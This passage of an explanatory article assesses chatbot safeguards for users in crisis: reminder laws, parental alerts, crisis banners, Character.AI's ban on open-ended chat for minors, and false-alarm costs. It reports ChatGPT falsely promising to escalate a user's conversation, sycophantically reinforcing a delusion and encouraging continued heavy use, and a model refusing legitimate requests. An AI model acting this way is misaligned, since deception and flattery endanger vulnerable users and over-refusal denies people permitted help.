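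Some states now require reminders. Under California's SB 243, operators of companion chatbots must remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, at least every three hours of continuing use. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to tell both adults and minors that they aren't talking to a human, at the start and then at least every three hours.

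The evidence doesn't support three hours as the right interval. At one turn per minute, a user would have taken 180 turns by then, but most of the decline Salmani and Lewis measured came within the first six replies.

Reminders every three hours would also miss many heavy users. The Raines say Adam averaged 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. If he spread that over several sessions, a timer that restarted with each session might never have reached three hours. Allan Brooks might have received up to 100 reminders over his 300 hours with ChatGPT, but they might not have helped, because its replies had already overcome his repeated doubts.

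Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human may also fail to address their delusions. Brooks's delusion was about mathematics, and he could hold it while knowing he was talking to software. Someone who believes the AI is conscious can readily agree that it isn't human. A reminder doesn't remove anything from the context either, so if the user carries on, the model still reads the same history.

There is still a reasonable case for reminders or some other interruption, perhaps an earlier one. Reminders cost little to add, and a break gives someone a chance to sleep or talk to another person. Heavy use is also associated with greater dependence on the chatbot, although the trials haven't shown that it causes the dependence. But developers may have little incentive to make interruptions effective. The Decoder reported that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described "interactions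 with real people" as competition for ChatGPT.

Washington State's HB 2225, which Governor Bob Ferguson signed on 24 March 2026, also covers the methods chatbots use to keep people talking. Loring (2026) writes in *Does Your Chatbot Have Trust Issues?* that the law targets "manipulative engagement techniques," including chatbots that mimic romantic relationships with minors, and lets private parties sue over violations. Loring lists Maine, New Hampshire and Utah among the other states with similar measures. A rule against manipulation applies from the first message, whereas a timer does nothing until hours later. But "manipulative" is much harder to define than "three hours," so the effect of Washington's law will depend on how courts interpret the term.

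### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

A chatbot's failure to respond safely matters less if another person learns that the user is in danger. Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT accounts to their teenagers'. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. In February 2026, OpenAI also announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact who would receive such alerts.

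The earlier cases show why safeguards need to act on what they detect. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems flagged Adam's messages but never stopped a conversation. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Adler also says ChatGPT falsely promised Brooks that it would escalate the conversation within OpenAI.

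The parental alerts often failed to arrive when Common Sense Media tested them, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. Testers used new teen accounts linked to parent accounts and talked for up to an hour about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but the parent accounts received no alerts. Alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

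OpenAI rejected the findings, saying that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. If so, the test understates how well the alerts normally work. But it would also mean that a new account is unprotected at first, when a teenager may already be in crisis.

Common Sense Media also found that ChatGPT failed to refer users to a professional or hotline in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought a referral was necessary. In OpenAI's tests for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm. Both results can be accurate, because OpenAI checks for replies that break its rules, while Common Sense Media also counted failures to offer help.

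Lebanon24 reported that ChatGPT pointed the teenager to a trusted adult in 94% of crisis conversations where another person was the source of danger. It did so much less often when the problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT or talking to it all night. When one tester said friends thought he talked to ChatGPT too much, ChatGPT acknowledged the concern but added that he didn't have to stop.

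Common Sense Media says its tests are independent, and it discloses funding from the OpenAI Foundation and from companies whose products it evaluates.

### What Anthropic has added

Anthropic's crisis banner also appears when a fictional story centers on suicide or self-harm, and its helplines come from ThroughLine, a network of crisis services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic hasn't published how often the classifier behind the banner misses a crisis. *What AI Chatbots Get Wrong in a Crisis* (Moen, 2026) reports that a different chatbot, made for consumer health, showed its banner in only 4 of 14 test cases that involved suicidal thoughts. Moen's page belongs to the maker of a competing app, so the result is a reason for more testing rather than firm evidence.

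Anthropic also inserts reminders of Claude's instructions into long conversations, but it hasn't reported a test comparing conversations with and without them. If they work about as well as the short reminders in the role-play experiment by Leins and colleagues, they help but don't solve the problem.

Since August 2025, some Claude models have been able to end a conversation. Anthropic built this feature for persistently abusive chats, as part of its work on the possible welfare of AI models, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being* (2025). It was not built as a safeguard against delusional spirals. Anthropic has told Claude not to use it when users show signs that they might hurt themselves or others, as techyes' *Anthropic claude ai chatbot end harmful conversations* reports. That exception makes sense because ending the chat could leave a person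 in crisis with nobody to talk to.

In its independent assessment, Common Sense Media praised Claude's crisis features, including an option to call or text a helpline directly from the app. It still advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support, because Claude often misjudges whether to inform, listen or refer someone elsewhere, a problem the helpline option doesn't fix.

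### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI removed long conversations for users under 18. This is the only measure here that eliminates both decline and accumulation, provided the company can identify minors and they don't move to another chatbot. Its temporary two-hour daily limit could only reduce accumulation. At a constant failure rate of 1% per reply, halving a day's use from 200 replies to 100 would lower the chance of at least one failure from 87% to 63%.

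No published results show whether harm fell after the ban. Age checks are a weak point. Business Today reported that in the test of ChatGPT for Teens, accounts registered to adults didn't switch to the under-18 version even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A teenager who loses access to companion characters may also turn to a general assistant, as Adam Raine did for other reasons, and the risk would move to a different company.

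### The costs

Safeguards that look for rare crises produce many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users, or 150 in every 100,000, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Per 100,000 users, a detector that caught 90% of these people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. With 800 million weekly users, it would produce about eight million false alarms a week. Human reviewers couldn't check them all, and a stricter threshold would miss more people in danger.

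A false alarm does little harm if it only shows the user a helpline, but it can do much more if it alerts a parent, brings a stranger to read the conversation or leads to a call to the police. Trained staff at OpenAI review flagged accounts and conversations, and the company notifies law enforcement when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. People who know this may stop confiding in ChatGPT. Trusted contacts pose a further problem when a user becomes paranoid, because he may come to believe that the contact he named months earlier is plotting against him.

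More caution can also make ordinary conversations worse. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more, and it corrected course in 37% of possibly sycophantic conversations, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic found that the pushback could feel excessive and reduced it in Opus. OpenAI noted that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores for resisting attempts to get around its rules may reflect a tendency to refuse too many requests, including legitimate ones.

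OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences between ordinary replies with and without safety summaries. That is reassuring for most users, but those whose chats trigger a summary are the most likely to notice a change. For example, someone who once mentioned suicidal thoughts may find ChatGPT guarded when they ask for help with a dark novel, and not know why.

Some people also lose a source of comfort. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for its under-18 users 27 days after announcing the change. A teenager who had come to rely on one character every evening could be at risk during that withdrawal, and the company would have good reason to offer human support.
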